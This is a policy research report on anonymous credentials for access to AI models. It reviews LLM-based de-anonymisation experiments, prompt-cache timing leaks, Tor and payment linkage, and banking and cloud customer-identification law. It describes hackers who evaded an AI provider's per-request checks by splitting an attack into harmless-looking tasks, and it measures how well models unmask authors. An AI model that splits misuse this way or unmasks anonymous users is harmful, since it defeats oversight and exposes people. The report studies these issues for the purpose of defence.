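OpenGradient's *Private Inference* already combines a relay, which separates the customer's identity from the request, with a protected processor, which decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the company that runs the model. That company can still read the prompt and refuse it without knowing who sent it.

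## Experiments on linking users and on detecting misuse

Even if the credential is sound, the provider still sees the customer's questions, when they arrive, and how the customer paid. Researchers have tested how well such clues identify people, but mostly on reviews and online comments rather than questions to AI models. They know much less about how much misuse a provider would miss if it could not tell which requests came from the same customer.

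### Recognising people by their writing

Like the virus laboratory, scientists who review conference papers write about specialised subjects and expect to stay anonymous. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, collected 147,367 anonymous reviews from three years of a machine-learning conference and looked for reviews by the same person. For each test review, their software picked the 2,000 most similar texts. A language model compared these in groups of ten, kept the two most likely matches from each group, and repeated the process until 20 or fewer remained. The software ran this tournament five times and added up the scores.

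Nine reviewers supplied 25 test cases and reported which of the suggested reviews they had written. The top five suggestions included a correct one in 28% of cases and the top twenty in 44%, compared with 0.03% and 0.13% for random guessing. The top-five result is based on only seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. An attacker would also have to work out which of the suggestions was right.

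Newer models don't need a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access, and asked who wrote it. One member of the team had helped run the ICML 2020 conference, so the team could test the models on 15,136 reviews whose authors had never been made public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. On public texts, when the model put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

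The models mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it reported knowing well, but none by people it reported not knowing. A professor with twenty years of publications is therefore easier to recognise than a new graduate student, even if both use the same kind of credential. The subject of a text can also help identify who wrote it. Given five keywords describing a new paper and asked to name two researchers in the area, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. A laboratory that explains its project to a model may reveal about as much as an abstract does.

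Rewriting the text with another model helps only partly. It cut Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews.

People usually write less to a chatbot than in a review. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could still recognise users from real conversations, which had a median length of about 50 words. The simulated provider was told who had written some of the older conversations and tried to match the newest quarter to those people. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known programmers using coding agents, though there were only about 30 of them, and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known users of a general chatbot. Software that removed names and disguised writing style made almost no difference.

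At these rates, the provider also mistook 10% of the people it had never seen before for people it knew. If a chatbot had 1,000 anonymous users and the provider had seen 500 of them before, it would identify about 50 of those correctly and mistake about 50 of the others for somebody it knew. That is too unreliable to support an accusation, but good enough for advertising or for choosing whom to investigate.

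More candidates make matching harder, but not by much. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched professional profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. When set so that nine in ten guesses were correct, their system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The people in this test had once linked the two profiles publicly, so they may have been easier to match than people who try to hide. But a pool of four hundred laboratories would be smaller than either of the pools tested.

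Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify scientists from interviews about how they used AI in their research. An AI interviewer had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. An AI agent with web access named nine of 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, and two wrongly. In similar tests on online profiles, each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

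### Calculating the anonymity set

Suppose 40 laboratories are licensed to work with one class of virus, and a licensed user sends a question at three in the morning. If the provider can find out that only three of the laboratories work at night, perhaps from their websites, the anonymity set shrinks from 40 to 3.

Even 3 may be too generous. If one laboratory does 80% of the night work and the other two do 10% each, a provider that always guesses the busiest will be right four times out of five. The effective size of the set is 2^H, where H is the entropy:

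H = −(0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 2 · 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.92

2^0.92 ≈ 1.9

The busiest laboratory's anonymity is therefore slightly worse than if it were hiding behind one equally likely alternative.

Linking sessions shrinks the set of possible customers further. Suppose laboratories A, B and C are working on Monday night, and B, D and E on Tuesday night. A provider that knows the same customer used the service on both nights can conclude that it was B. If the credential showings are unlinkable, the provider has two sets of three laboratories and no reason to combine them, unless the writing or subject matter connects the two sessions.

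*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a real case in which a web-connected AI agent received masked ChatGPT conversations from a research group of at most twelve people. The agent correctly named one member by combining the affiliation, topic, rough location, job and dates mentioned in the conversations. One success doesn't show how often such attempts work, but it illustrates how facts that each fit many people can together identify one person.

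The largest chip rentals are the hardest to keep anonymous. A training job that occupies 20,000 chips for two months may be the only one of its kind in that data centre. If only ten companies in the world could afford such a job, and only two of them lack a comparable cluster of their own, the cloud company can narrow the customer down to those two without any other evidence. It can then wait to see which of them announces a new model. A chatbot user can hide real requests among cheap dummy ones, but a dummy training run would cost as much as a real one. None of the linking experiments described here used large computing jobs, so this argument rests on the small number of possible customers, not on a measured success rate.

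### Leaks from shared caches

Model servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt. If another prompt starts with the same words, the server reuses the stored work and begins its answer sooner. A customer can therefore test a guess about how someone else's prompt begins by sending the guess and timing the reply.

NVD's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) is the official record of such a leak in vLLM, a popular program for running models. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes the test behind that record, which used a 70-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Response times distinguished matching from non-matching prompts with a score of 0.57 when one token matched and 0.99 when eight did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0.

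Commercial services had the same weakness. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues timed responses from 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of these one customer's prompts could speed up responses to another's. At least five providers then made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the leak's strength depends on the length of the matching text, model size, hardware and server load.

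The leak is mainly useful to other customers, because the provider already has the prompts. The former Hugging Face engineer who criticised Crapis and Buterin's payment design cited the vLLM flaw as evidence that a provider could link a customer's anonymous requests. That is plausible, but the engineer gave no measurements, and the vLLM test only detected matching text. A provider can usually link requests more easily by reading them. Chat programs normally resend the whole conversation with every new question, so using a fresh credential for each question doesn't hide that the questions belong together. A laboratory that starts every session with the same long instructions also lets the provider link those sessions.

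### Network traffic and payments

Tor hides a customer's network address by passing traffic through three relays. Someone who can watch both ends may still match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out by the timing and size of the packets. Methods for matching traffic keep improving. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 60% higher detection rates than earlier systems on very noisy traffic.

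But most tests make the task too easy. In *InstantCoFFEA*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who runs some of Tor's relays and sees 13,889 connections going in and 36,300 coming out. These form about 504 million possible pairs, only 352 of them real. A method that wrongly accepted one pair in a million would produce about 500 false matches, more than the number of real ones. Their method scored 0.96 out of 1 in the usual test but 0.53 when real matches were this rare. An AI company normally sees only the far end of the connection, so it would also need help from relay operators or an internet provider near the customer.

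The customer's internet provider can sometimes learn the topic of a conversation, though not its words, and may know exactly whose connection it is. Models send their answers in small encrypted pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the size and timing of these pieces to distinguish conversations about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, across 28 models. They estimated that for 17 of the models, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about this topic, an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations without a false alarm. Padding the pieces or sending them in larger batches reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

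Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on payments for AI. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding about mobile phone records, in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people. Purchase records also contain dates and amounts. Suppose 200 named customers buy blind-signed credits in one month, and five of them spend at least $10,000. If an anonymous customer then submits one job costing $9,000, the provider can narrow the buyer down to those five, provided that nobody has saved credits from earlier months or traded them. Selling the credits in $100 packs would not prevent this, because the sales records would still show who bought a hundred packs.

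### Whether separate protections add up

Supporters of anonymous access can reply that nobody expects a credential to do everything. The credential hides who was vetted, a relay hides the network address, and confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected processor, hides the text. The experiments partly support this reply, because each clue has a different remedy:

| Clue | Who can use it | What would reduce it |
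|---|---|---|
| Wording and subject of the questions | The provider | Confidential computing |
| Response times from a shared cache | Other customers | Separate caches or delayed answers |
| Traffic entering and leaving Tor | Someone watching both ends | Extra delays and dummy traffic |
| Size and timing of encrypted answers | The customer's internet provider | Padding and batching, in part |
| Date and amount of payment | The seller of the credits | More buyers and a long wait before use |
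| Size and length of a computing job | The cloud company | No cheap remedy |

A customer who leaves out one layer of protection can lose most of the benefit of the others. Pham and colleagues assumed a trustworthy relay that removed the name, network address and timing from every request, and the provider still recognised people by their text. Confidential computing would block that attack if nobody at the provider could read the prompts, but staff would then lose the text they use to investigate misuse. It also would not hide how many chips a customer rents, because the cloud company has to bill for them.

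### What a provider misses without linked sessions

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Almost any one of those exchanges could have come from an ordinary customer.

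Linking questions from the same laboratory can make misuse much easier to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the four hundred laboratories sends 1,000 questions a day, and an automatic filter wrongly flags 1% of honest laboratories' questions. One laboratory is working on a weapon, and the filter flags 5% of its questions. If the provider can't link questions, it sees about 3,990 false alarms and 50 real ones, and can't tell them apart. If it can link them, it sees about 10 flags, give or take 3, from a typical honest laboratory and 50 from the dangerous one. In practice the difference would be less clear, because honest laboratories that study dangerous viruses would trigger the filter more often than others.

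Company reports are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only the campaigns that the companies caught, and don't show how many of those a check on each request would also have caught. The 24,000 accounts also show a weakness of ordinary accounts, since the provider had to discover that thousands of apparently separate customers were connected. Creating that many accounts would have been much harder if each organisation could get only one credential from a careful issuer, with a limit on its use.

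Anthropic has acted as if it needs a record of past conversations. Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown* reports that the company required prompts and answers from Fable 5 and its more restricted sister models to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes, even when business customers had negotiated no storage. Staff could read conversations that the monitoring system flagged.

A provider can sometimes spot a pattern of misuse without knowing which customer is behind it. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence against attackers who probe a shared cache. These attackers have to try many different continuations of the same opening text, so the system counts the continuations of each text across all accounts. When the count gets too high, it delays the answers so that their timing reveals nothing. In tests on three families of models, this reduced the attacks almost to guesswork.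 Giving every customer a separate cache also works, but it made typical users of a mid-sized model wait about 45% longer for the first word. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that AI services warn one another about attacks by sharing privacy-preserving fingerprints. Such methods suit attacks that repeat something recognisable, but they could miss fifty different questions about one dangerous project, since those may have no text in common.

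The provider could also try to rebuild customers' histories from their writing. Pham and colleagues grouped anonymous conversations by author and scored 0.4–0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines. A provider that relied on such groups would often blame one customer for another's questions and would undo the anonymity it had promised.

### Pseudonyms that expire

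A compromise is to let the provider link a customer's sessions for a limited time. A blocklist whose label stays the same all day already does this, and the period can be longer. With a weekly label, the customer's serial number becomes a pseudonym:

N = PRF(K, provider, week).

The provider can count flags, notice a suspicious series of questions and block the customer for the rest of the week. On Monday the customer gets a new pseudonym that the provider can't link to the old one, so a longer ban requires a blocklist proof. Other providers see different pseudonyms.

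As with LLM-Tor's long-lived tokens, one identifying question exposes everything else under the same pseudonym, so it matters how long each pseudonym lasts. Suppose a laboratory has 48 conversations in four weeks, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the laboratory's identity. With a monthly pseudonym, there is a 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38%, chance that at least one conversation does so and exposes all 48. On average, the laboratory loses anonymity in about 18 conversations. Weekly pseudonyms reduce this to about 5, and fully unlinkable sessions to about half a conversation.

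The real difference is probably larger, because longer histories are easier to recognise. Lermen and colleagues used people's comments to match them across film forums, and found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Shorter periods give better privacy but hide misuse that develops slowly.

A pseudonym could instead last for one project, with the project's number in place of the week. The provider could then follow a vaccine study from beginning to end without connecting it to the laboratory's other work. But someone would have to limit the number of projects, or a customer could start a new one for every question. If the issuer approved each project, it would learn more about the laboratory's plans.

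A provider can check each request separately without linking requests to one another. This lets it refuse a question that is dangerous in itself, which may be enough for some restricted models, but it doesn't detect a harmful project divided into harmless-looking parts. A provider that makes its filter stricter to compensate will refuse more legitimate research.

Storing prompts for a short time lets staff search recent requests when they learn of a new kind of attack. If sessions are unlinkable, the search will return individual questions instead of a customer's history. Stored prompts also put customers at risk, and the risk grows as models improve. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified nearly twice as many of the Reddit accounts in Desai and colleagues' test. Next year's models may be able to identify who wrote a prompt that is anonymous today, so deleting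 prompts after 30 days offers some protection beyond a promise not to look at them.

### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have compared misuse detection with and without linkable accounts. An AI company could run one on its own records by giving three groups of investigators the same requests from a past month that included confirmed cases of misuse. One group would see the account behind each request, another would see pseudonyms that changed weekly, and the third would see no identifiers. The company could then compare how long each group took, how many cases it found, and how many innocent customers it suspected.

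The company would have to include cases that it first learned about from outsiders, such as the police or another company. Otherwise the test would favour linked accounts, because the company had used them to find the cases. It would also have to remove names and other identifying details from the prompts, or the third group could rebuild some of the histories from the prompts' contents.

The linking experiments need a similar test with realistic customers. Researchers have not yet measured how often a provider could recognise licensed biologists who used an anonymous credential, a relay and a protected processor together. They also have not measured how often a cloud company could tell which of ten possible customers was training a model.

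## Banking and digital-identity law: where a proof can replace a name

Banking laws on customer checks do not bind companies that sell access to AI models, but a government that wants to know who uses AI could copy them, and Egan and Heim already borrowed from them for their proposal on cloud companies. A close copy would leave little room for anonymous credentials. Banks in America and Europe may now accept some signed digital documents instead of a plastic ID card, but they must still learn the customer's name. Laws on age checks and identity wallets are more permissive and let people prove a single fact about themselves.

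### What a bank must find out

The Financial Action Task Force's tenth recommendation requires banks to identify their customers from independent sources, and countries set the details. In the United States, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus the date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners may give a passport number. The bank's procedures must allow it to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

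In 2024 the European Union passed a stricter law, Regulation 2024/1624, which takes effect for most of the businesses it covers on 10 July 2027. A bank will then need all of a person's names, their place and date of birth, nationalities, address and any national identification number. A company will have to supply its legal form, addresses, country of creation and the names of its legal representatives.

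A flawless zero-knowledge proof that a government had identified the virus laboratory would not satisfy either law, because both require the bank to obtain the laboratory's name. Selective disclosure could only hide facts that the laws don't require, such as the height printed on an American driving licence.

### The duties one by one

Credentials are best at verification. An issuer's signature is much harder to forge than a photograph of a card, and the EU regulation lets a bank rely on electronic identification instead of a passport if the system meets the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance. These are the EU's two higher grades for how reliably a system establishes who somebody is.

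It is harder for a proof to replace the name of a beneficial owner. Under the regulation, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, or who controls it in some other way. To calculate an indirect stake, the bank multiplies the holdings along each chain of ownership and adds the results. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the laboratory, her stake is 30%, so she is a beneficial owner. If issuers had signed every shareholding, a zero-knowledge proof could verify this arithmetic without naming her. But the bank must be satisfied that it knows who she is. It must also consult the official register of owners and report any discrepancy, other than minor errors, within 14 days.

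The Code of Federal Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* gives American banks a similar duty to keep owners' details up to date. The details that banks must collect can also change. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that writes these rules. The proposal concerns how often banks collect owners' information and, among other things, owners' immigration status. If a new rule requires a fact that the customer's credential doesn't contain, the customer has to go back to the issuer.

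A European bank must also understand why the customer wants the account and, where necessary, where the money comes from. A credential could contain the laboratory's field of research, but an issuer cannot certify today where next year's funding will come from. The bank must check the customer and its owners against the sanctions list regularly, and again whenever the authorities add a name, so a dated credential would need constant renewal.

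Monitoring means comparing a customer's transactions with what the bank knows about the customer. With unlinkable showings, the bank could not tell which transactions came from the same customer, so it would have no series to examine. A lasting pseudonym would let it notice a sudden jump in payments, but it could not tell that the payments were odd for, say, a small laboratory in Lyon unless the credential also revealed the customer's size and city.

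The bank must keep its records for five years after the customer relationship ends, and the EU regulation forbids redacting them. A firm may store references instead of copies if nobody can alter the information and the firm can give it to the authorities immediately. A reference could point to a file at the issuer, which would keep passport scans off the firm's own servers, but the firm must still obtain the information first.

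A bank could report a suspicious payment by an anonymous customer, but investigators would need an issuer or an opening key to find out who made it. European authorities can also ask whether a particular person has been a customer in the past five years. A bank with anonymous customers couldn't answer unless it used something like Jarecki and Shmatikov's escrow scheme, which can be used to find a named person's transactions.

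| Duty | What an anonymous credential could do | Would it satisfy banking law? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Prove that an issuer has done so | No, the bank must obtain the name |
| Verify the identity | Prove that a document is genuine and in date | Yes, if the bank also receives the required data |
| Find the beneficial owner | Prove facts about the owners | No, the bank must know who they are |
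| Understand the purpose | Show a licence or line of business | In part |
| Check sanctions lists | Show the date of an issuer's last check | Not alone, because the bank must do its own checks |
| Monitor transactions | Link them under a pseudonym | In part |
| Keep records | Supply a signed proof to store | No, the file must include the customer's data |
| Report suspicions | Leave the activity visible | In part, because the report would lack a name |

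These duties suit investigators who trace money between people and need to identify both sides. A model developer has a narrower problem if it only wants to keep unqualified people from using a dangerous model. It could solve much of that problem by requiring proof of a licence and limiting use, although it would still want to be able to hold someone responsible after an accident.

### American guidance on digital credentials

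The American government has become much more supportive of digital identity since 2025. Biometric Update's *US pushes digital identity as cornerstone of crypto ambitions* reported that a White House working group highlighted zero-knowledge proofs and selective disclosure in July 2025. The GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), required the Treasury to study new ways to fight financial crime. According to Orrick's *Treasury issues GENIUS Act report on innovative methods to combat illicit finance* (2026), the Treasury's request for comments drew more than 220 responses.

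The U.S. Treasury's *GENIUS Act Illicit Finance Innovation Congressional Report* (2026) followed a consultation in which about half of the respondents discussed digital identity. It describes portable credentials that a bank could issue after identifying a customer and that other banks could accept. These credentials were not yet widespread. The report also mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a way for people to prove "that they are who they claim to be" without revealing anything else. But this is still a proof of identity, and some companies recommended such tools because they would help the authorities connect a person to a crime.

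Banks told the Treasury that they were unsure whether examiners would let them use digital credentials instead of copying documents. The Treasury promised guidance. Coin Center's *Treasury's GENIUS report is encouraging* welcomed the Treasury's report and added that the Treasury still had to supply specifications.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, written with the banking regulators and published on 8 September 2026, confirms that a bank may accept a mobile driving licence or another government-issued digital credential. The credential must be in date, show nationality or residence, and contain a photograph or a similar safeguard. A bank may also accept credentials from private companies if it makes sure that the company authenticates people as carefully as the bank would. In both cases the bank must know the customer's true identity,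 and the answers do not change the underlying law. *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance* (McConvey, 2026) reports the same warning from the consultancy Anderson Insights.

NIST, the American standards agency, has worked with 29 partners from industry and government to draft a practical guide to mobile driving licences for financial institutions. The guidance helps with fraud more than with privacy, because a bank has to get a customer's address somehow, even though a mobile licence can hide that address from a bar.

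The Treasury drew on digital identity guidance that the Financial Action Task Force published in 2020, in a project the Treasury helped lead. The Treasury says the guidance helps governments and banks judge how far they can trust a digital identity system when they identify customers. A more trustworthy system gives a bank better evidence of a customer's name, but that does not mean the bank is allowed to do without the name.

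American regulators have also relaxed the rules on where a bank gets its information. They can exempt banks or types of account from the identification rule, and for years they have let banks obtain credit-card customers' details from third parties. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Allow Banks to Collect Customers' SSNs* describes a June 2025 order that lets many banks obtain taxpayer numbers from third parties for other accounts too. The bank still gets the number, but customers no longer have to enter it themselves.

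In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) and the banking regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers collect much the same information as banks do, but only from people who deal with them directly. Someone who buys a token from an exchange and sends it to a friend would not become the issuer's customer, and neither would the friend. The regulators thought that identifying every holder would be nearly impossible and might cripple the industry.

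An AI company could sell credits to named buyers and let them spend the credits anonymously. Under a rule modelled on the stablecoin proposal, whoever spends a credit would probably still count as a customer, because that person sends a question straight to the company. An intermediary such as the Open Anonymity station would fit the stablecoin comparison better, because the company deals only with the station. But the company would then have to trust the station to keep dangerous customers out.

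### Electronic identity and the European ban

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is writing the detailed standards. Its *Consultation Paper Draft RTS under Article 28(1)* (2026) covers the information firms must collect. In the February draft, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026) would require firms to verify remote customers with electronic identification at the "substantial" or "high" level, or with similarly approved services. An identity wallet would then be an obvious way to open an account from home. Banks and other financial firms will have to accept the EU wallet by late 2027, according to the U.S. Treasury.

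The wallet would then hand over the customer's details. SpringLex's *Article 32 Electronic identification means and relevant qualified trust services*, another part of the draft, ties the attributes in an electronic identity to the list of facts that a bank must collect. AMLA notes that the regulation makes no exemption from this list even for homeless people and others who can't produce ordinary documents, though a bank may get their details from other credible sources.

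From July 2027 the regulation also prohibits banks, other financial institutions and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban extends to any account that allows "the anonymisation of the customer account holder" or makes transactions harder to trace. An account whose holder's name was encrypted, so that only a group of trustees could read it, would probably be banned too. A chatbot subscription is not a bank account, so an AI company could still accept anonymous customers. Those customers might find it harder to pay anonymously, because the exchange or bank that supplied the money would know who they are.

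The regulation does allow anonymity for very small sums. If the risk is low, national supervisors may exempt a prepaid product from the duties to identify the customer and beneficial owner and to learn the customer's purpose. The product must hold no more than €150, must not be reloadable, and must be usable only for the issuer's own goods and services or those within a particular network. It must not be linked to a payment account or exchangeable for cash or cryptocurrency. The issuer must also monitor for suspicious transactions.

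This exemption resembles a use limit, because lawmakers accept an unidentified customer when the product itself restricts the harm one customer can do. They could similarly allow anonymous access to a small amount of AI computing power and require an identity check above it. But a buyer could collect a hundred €150 cards, so an AI version would need one allowance per person or organisation. Such an allowance would also work better for large amounts of computing than for biology, where one answer might be enough to do harm.

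The regulation forbids firms to use personal data collected under it for commercial purposes. A similar rule would be worth including in any law on AI customer checks, whether anonymous or named. It would stop a model's maker from using the laboratory's identity documents for marketing. It would also have to cover prompts and usage records, since a competitor would most like to see those.

### Laws that accept a single fact

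A shop that sells cigarettes needs to know only that the buyer is old enough. European age-verification policy follows this principle, and the Commission's specification names zero-knowledge proofs as the preferred method. Porcelli explains that from 24 December 2026, a company must register before requesting data from an EU identity wallet, but a website that checks only people's ages through the age-verification system does not have to.

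France goes further for pornographic sites. A 2024 standard from its media regulator, Arcom, requires them to offer at least one "double anonymity" method. With this method, the site doesn't learn who the visitor is, and whoever supplies the proof of age doesn't learn which site the visitor is using.

A law that only permits anonymous proofs may do little for privacy. Porcelli reports that in the American states that require age checks, a single provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors. It often asks for face photographs, government documents and the name of the site the person wants to visit. Companies chose this method even though the law required only proof of age.

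The EU's identity wallet is based on *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which revised the EU's broader rules on electronic identification, known as eIDAS. The regulation requires the wallet to support selective disclosure and generate pseudonyms. A company may not refuse a pseudonym unless European or national law requires it to identify the user. The wallet's technical framework must prevent issuers and others from tracking what people do with their documents, unless the user agrees. It must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability when a service does not need to identify the user.

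The wallet law is the most promising text for anonymous access to AI because it makes pseudonyms the default. If a law required only that a model's users be licensed biologists, a biologist could argue that the company had to accept proof of the licence under a pseudonym. That argument would fail if the law also required the company to record who its users were. Whoever writes the rules for AI therefore decides whether users must give their names.

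Even where the law favours the user, a company could still recognise them by the pseudonym when they return, and a biosafety authority would first have to issue digital licences.

### The dispute over the wallet

In June 2024 a group of cryptographers published a critique of the wallet's technical design. Some of them, including Anna Lysyanskaya and abhi shelat, had invented the credentials described in earlier sections. They pointed out that a website and an issuer could recognise a user by comparing the salted hashes in their records, even if the wallet showed each copy of a document only once. They concluded that the design could not provide the unlinkability described in the regulation, and recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS.

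The main objection to BBS signatures was practical, because they were not on European security agencies' agreed list of trusted cryptographic methods and the chips that protect keys in phones could not compute them. A government wallet has to pass security certification at the "high" level of assurance, and officials did not want to build it on a signature that certifiers had not approved.

Both sides had a point. Approval takes years, and a flaw in a national identity system would do far more damage than one in a student course survey. But the lack of approval only explains why the wallet fell short of the law; it doesn't make the wallet compliant. The regulation's wording is open to some argument, since a framework can "enable" a technique that the first wallets don't use. Even if that reading is right, it doesn't protect people whose wallets are linkable today.

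Google's Longfellow system weakened the objection because it works with the approved signatures that issuers already use. Certifiers would still have to examine the proof system, however. The Commission has since published specifications for both routes. TS13 allows any suitable proof system and defines how to use Longfellow, while TS14 builds on signatures of the same general kind as BBS.

By late October 2026 the Commission had formally accepted unlinkable showings but had not put them into use. Porcelli found that the software library behind the official model wallet offered Longfellow as an option, documented for in-person showings. The model wallet itself did not use it, so countries that build their wallets from the model will start with linkable showings unless they add the proofs themselves. Neither specification covers pseudonyms, and the published Longfellow program always reveals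 at least one attribute.

An AI company that relied on the first wallets could promise not to compare records with the issuers, but users would have to trust it to keep that promise. That may be acceptable for an ordinary chatbot. A laboratory that fears its own government would want a stronger guarantee that doesn't depend on such a promise, since the government might be the issuer.

### Identifying a customer once

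The usual compromise is for one regulated organisation to identify the customer and keep the file, while other companies accept its proof. A bank might inspect a laboratory's papers, trace its owners and sign a credential. The laboratory could then show the credential to several AI companies without revealing the papers. If something went wrong, a court could order the bank to produce the file, provided that what the laboratory had shown contained something the bank could recognise or an authority could open.

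Banking law already lets firms rely on each other's customer checks, but the customer does not stay anonymous. Under the EU regulation, the relying firm must obtain the necessary information about the customer and arrange to receive copies of the documents within five working days of asking. The firm it relies on must be subject to the same rules or equivalent ones, so a biosafety authority would not qualify. The relying firm can use the other firm's checks only for identity, ownership and purpose, and must still do sanctions checks and monitoring itself.

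American banks may rely on another financial institution's identity checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and it is required to run its own anti-money-laundering programme. The customer must also have a relationship with that institution, which must certify its checks every year under a contract. The Treasury plans to explore legislation with Congress that would make it easier for other companies to identify people and issue credentials that banks can accept. An AI law would need a similar provision to let licensing authorities or universities act as issuers.

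A firm that is liable for mistakes in a customer check has a reason to want the customer's identity records. The EU regulation leaves the final responsibility with the firm that relies on someone else's check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Bank-Like Customer Identification Program Rules Proposed for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) finds the same principle in the American stablecoin proposal. If an AI company faced a large fine whenever an issuer vouched for a shell company, it would ask for the customer's name and check for itself, and customers would lose their anonymity even if the law allowed it.

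A law could instead protect a provider that accepted a valid credential from an approved issuer and checked that nobody had withdrawn it. The issuer would then be responsible for careless vetting, and the provider for ignoring misuse it could see. Issuers would probably charge more or refuse customers they found hard to assess. The law could also adopt half of the EU's rule on copies, so that the provider received only a proof at the start and the authorities received the documents after a serious incident.

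Whether this gets rid of the central database depends partly on how many providers each customer uses. Suppose ten AI companies hold passport copies for the same customers, and each company has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that at least one breach exposes those customers that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a single, equally secure bank held the only copies, the chance would be 2%.

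If each person used only one of the ten companies, each company would hold 10,000 files, and breaches would expose an average of 2,000 people a year. The average would be the same if the bank held all 100,000 files. The bank would be breached less often than the ten companies combined, but a breach would expose everyone's documents at once. Identifying customers once therefore reduces the danger mainly by removing duplicate files.

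The case for a credential is strongest when the issuer already has the customer's documents. A German savings bank must keep its customers' details whether or not they use AI, so signing a credential need not create another passport copy. Some of the Treasury's respondents warned that digital identity systems could create large new stores of personal data, while others thought the present habit of copying documents was more dangerous. IPTF, an Ethereum group that studies privacy for institutions, still lists reuse without a central identity database as an open question.

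An issuer may learn something from a request for a credential even if it receives no new documents. If the laboratory asks its bank for a credential that only a restricted biology model requires, the bank can guess what the laboratory is about to do, and may keep a record of the request for years. A credential that many services accept, or one that the bank gives every eligible customer in advance, would reveal much less to the bank.

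## Cloud, export-control and sanctions rules: what a proof would have to show

American rules on AI chips depend mostly on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A customer could prove that without giving its name, so these rules leave more room for an anonymous credential than banking law does. But they leave the seller to decide how much checking is enough, and a seller that fears a penalty will usually want the name. Sanctions law gives sellers another reason to want it, because a company can violate sanctions without having been careless.

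### Two plans to identify cloud customers

Egan and Heim based their 2023 plan on the total number of operations a customer buys, because a cloud company can work this out from its billing records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵, close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. The cloud company would check a customer's identity before the total passed the threshold, and would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

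Cloud companies would also look for signs of risk. Some concern the customer's background, such as unclear funding or a director's affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern. An issuer could investigate these and sign its conclusion, although people may disagree about which ties are "significant". Other signs, such as large amounts of data going to or from such a country, appear only once the customer is using the chips, so the cloud company would have to watch for them itself.

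In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a much broader rule. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have made American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers, even those on free trials. It was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who use American cloud services, and one from October 2023 about AI.

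Before opening an account, the cloud company would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. For a corporate customer, it would also have needed the name of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. It would have recorded the network addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each visit, and kept the file for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The file would therefore have linked a verified name to a usage history, which is what an anonymous credential is meant to prevent.

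The rule would not have applied to American customers with American owners. But an anonymous proof of American status would probably not have satisfied the rule, because the cloud company would have had to make reasonable efforts to learn the "true identity" of anyone who claimed that status.

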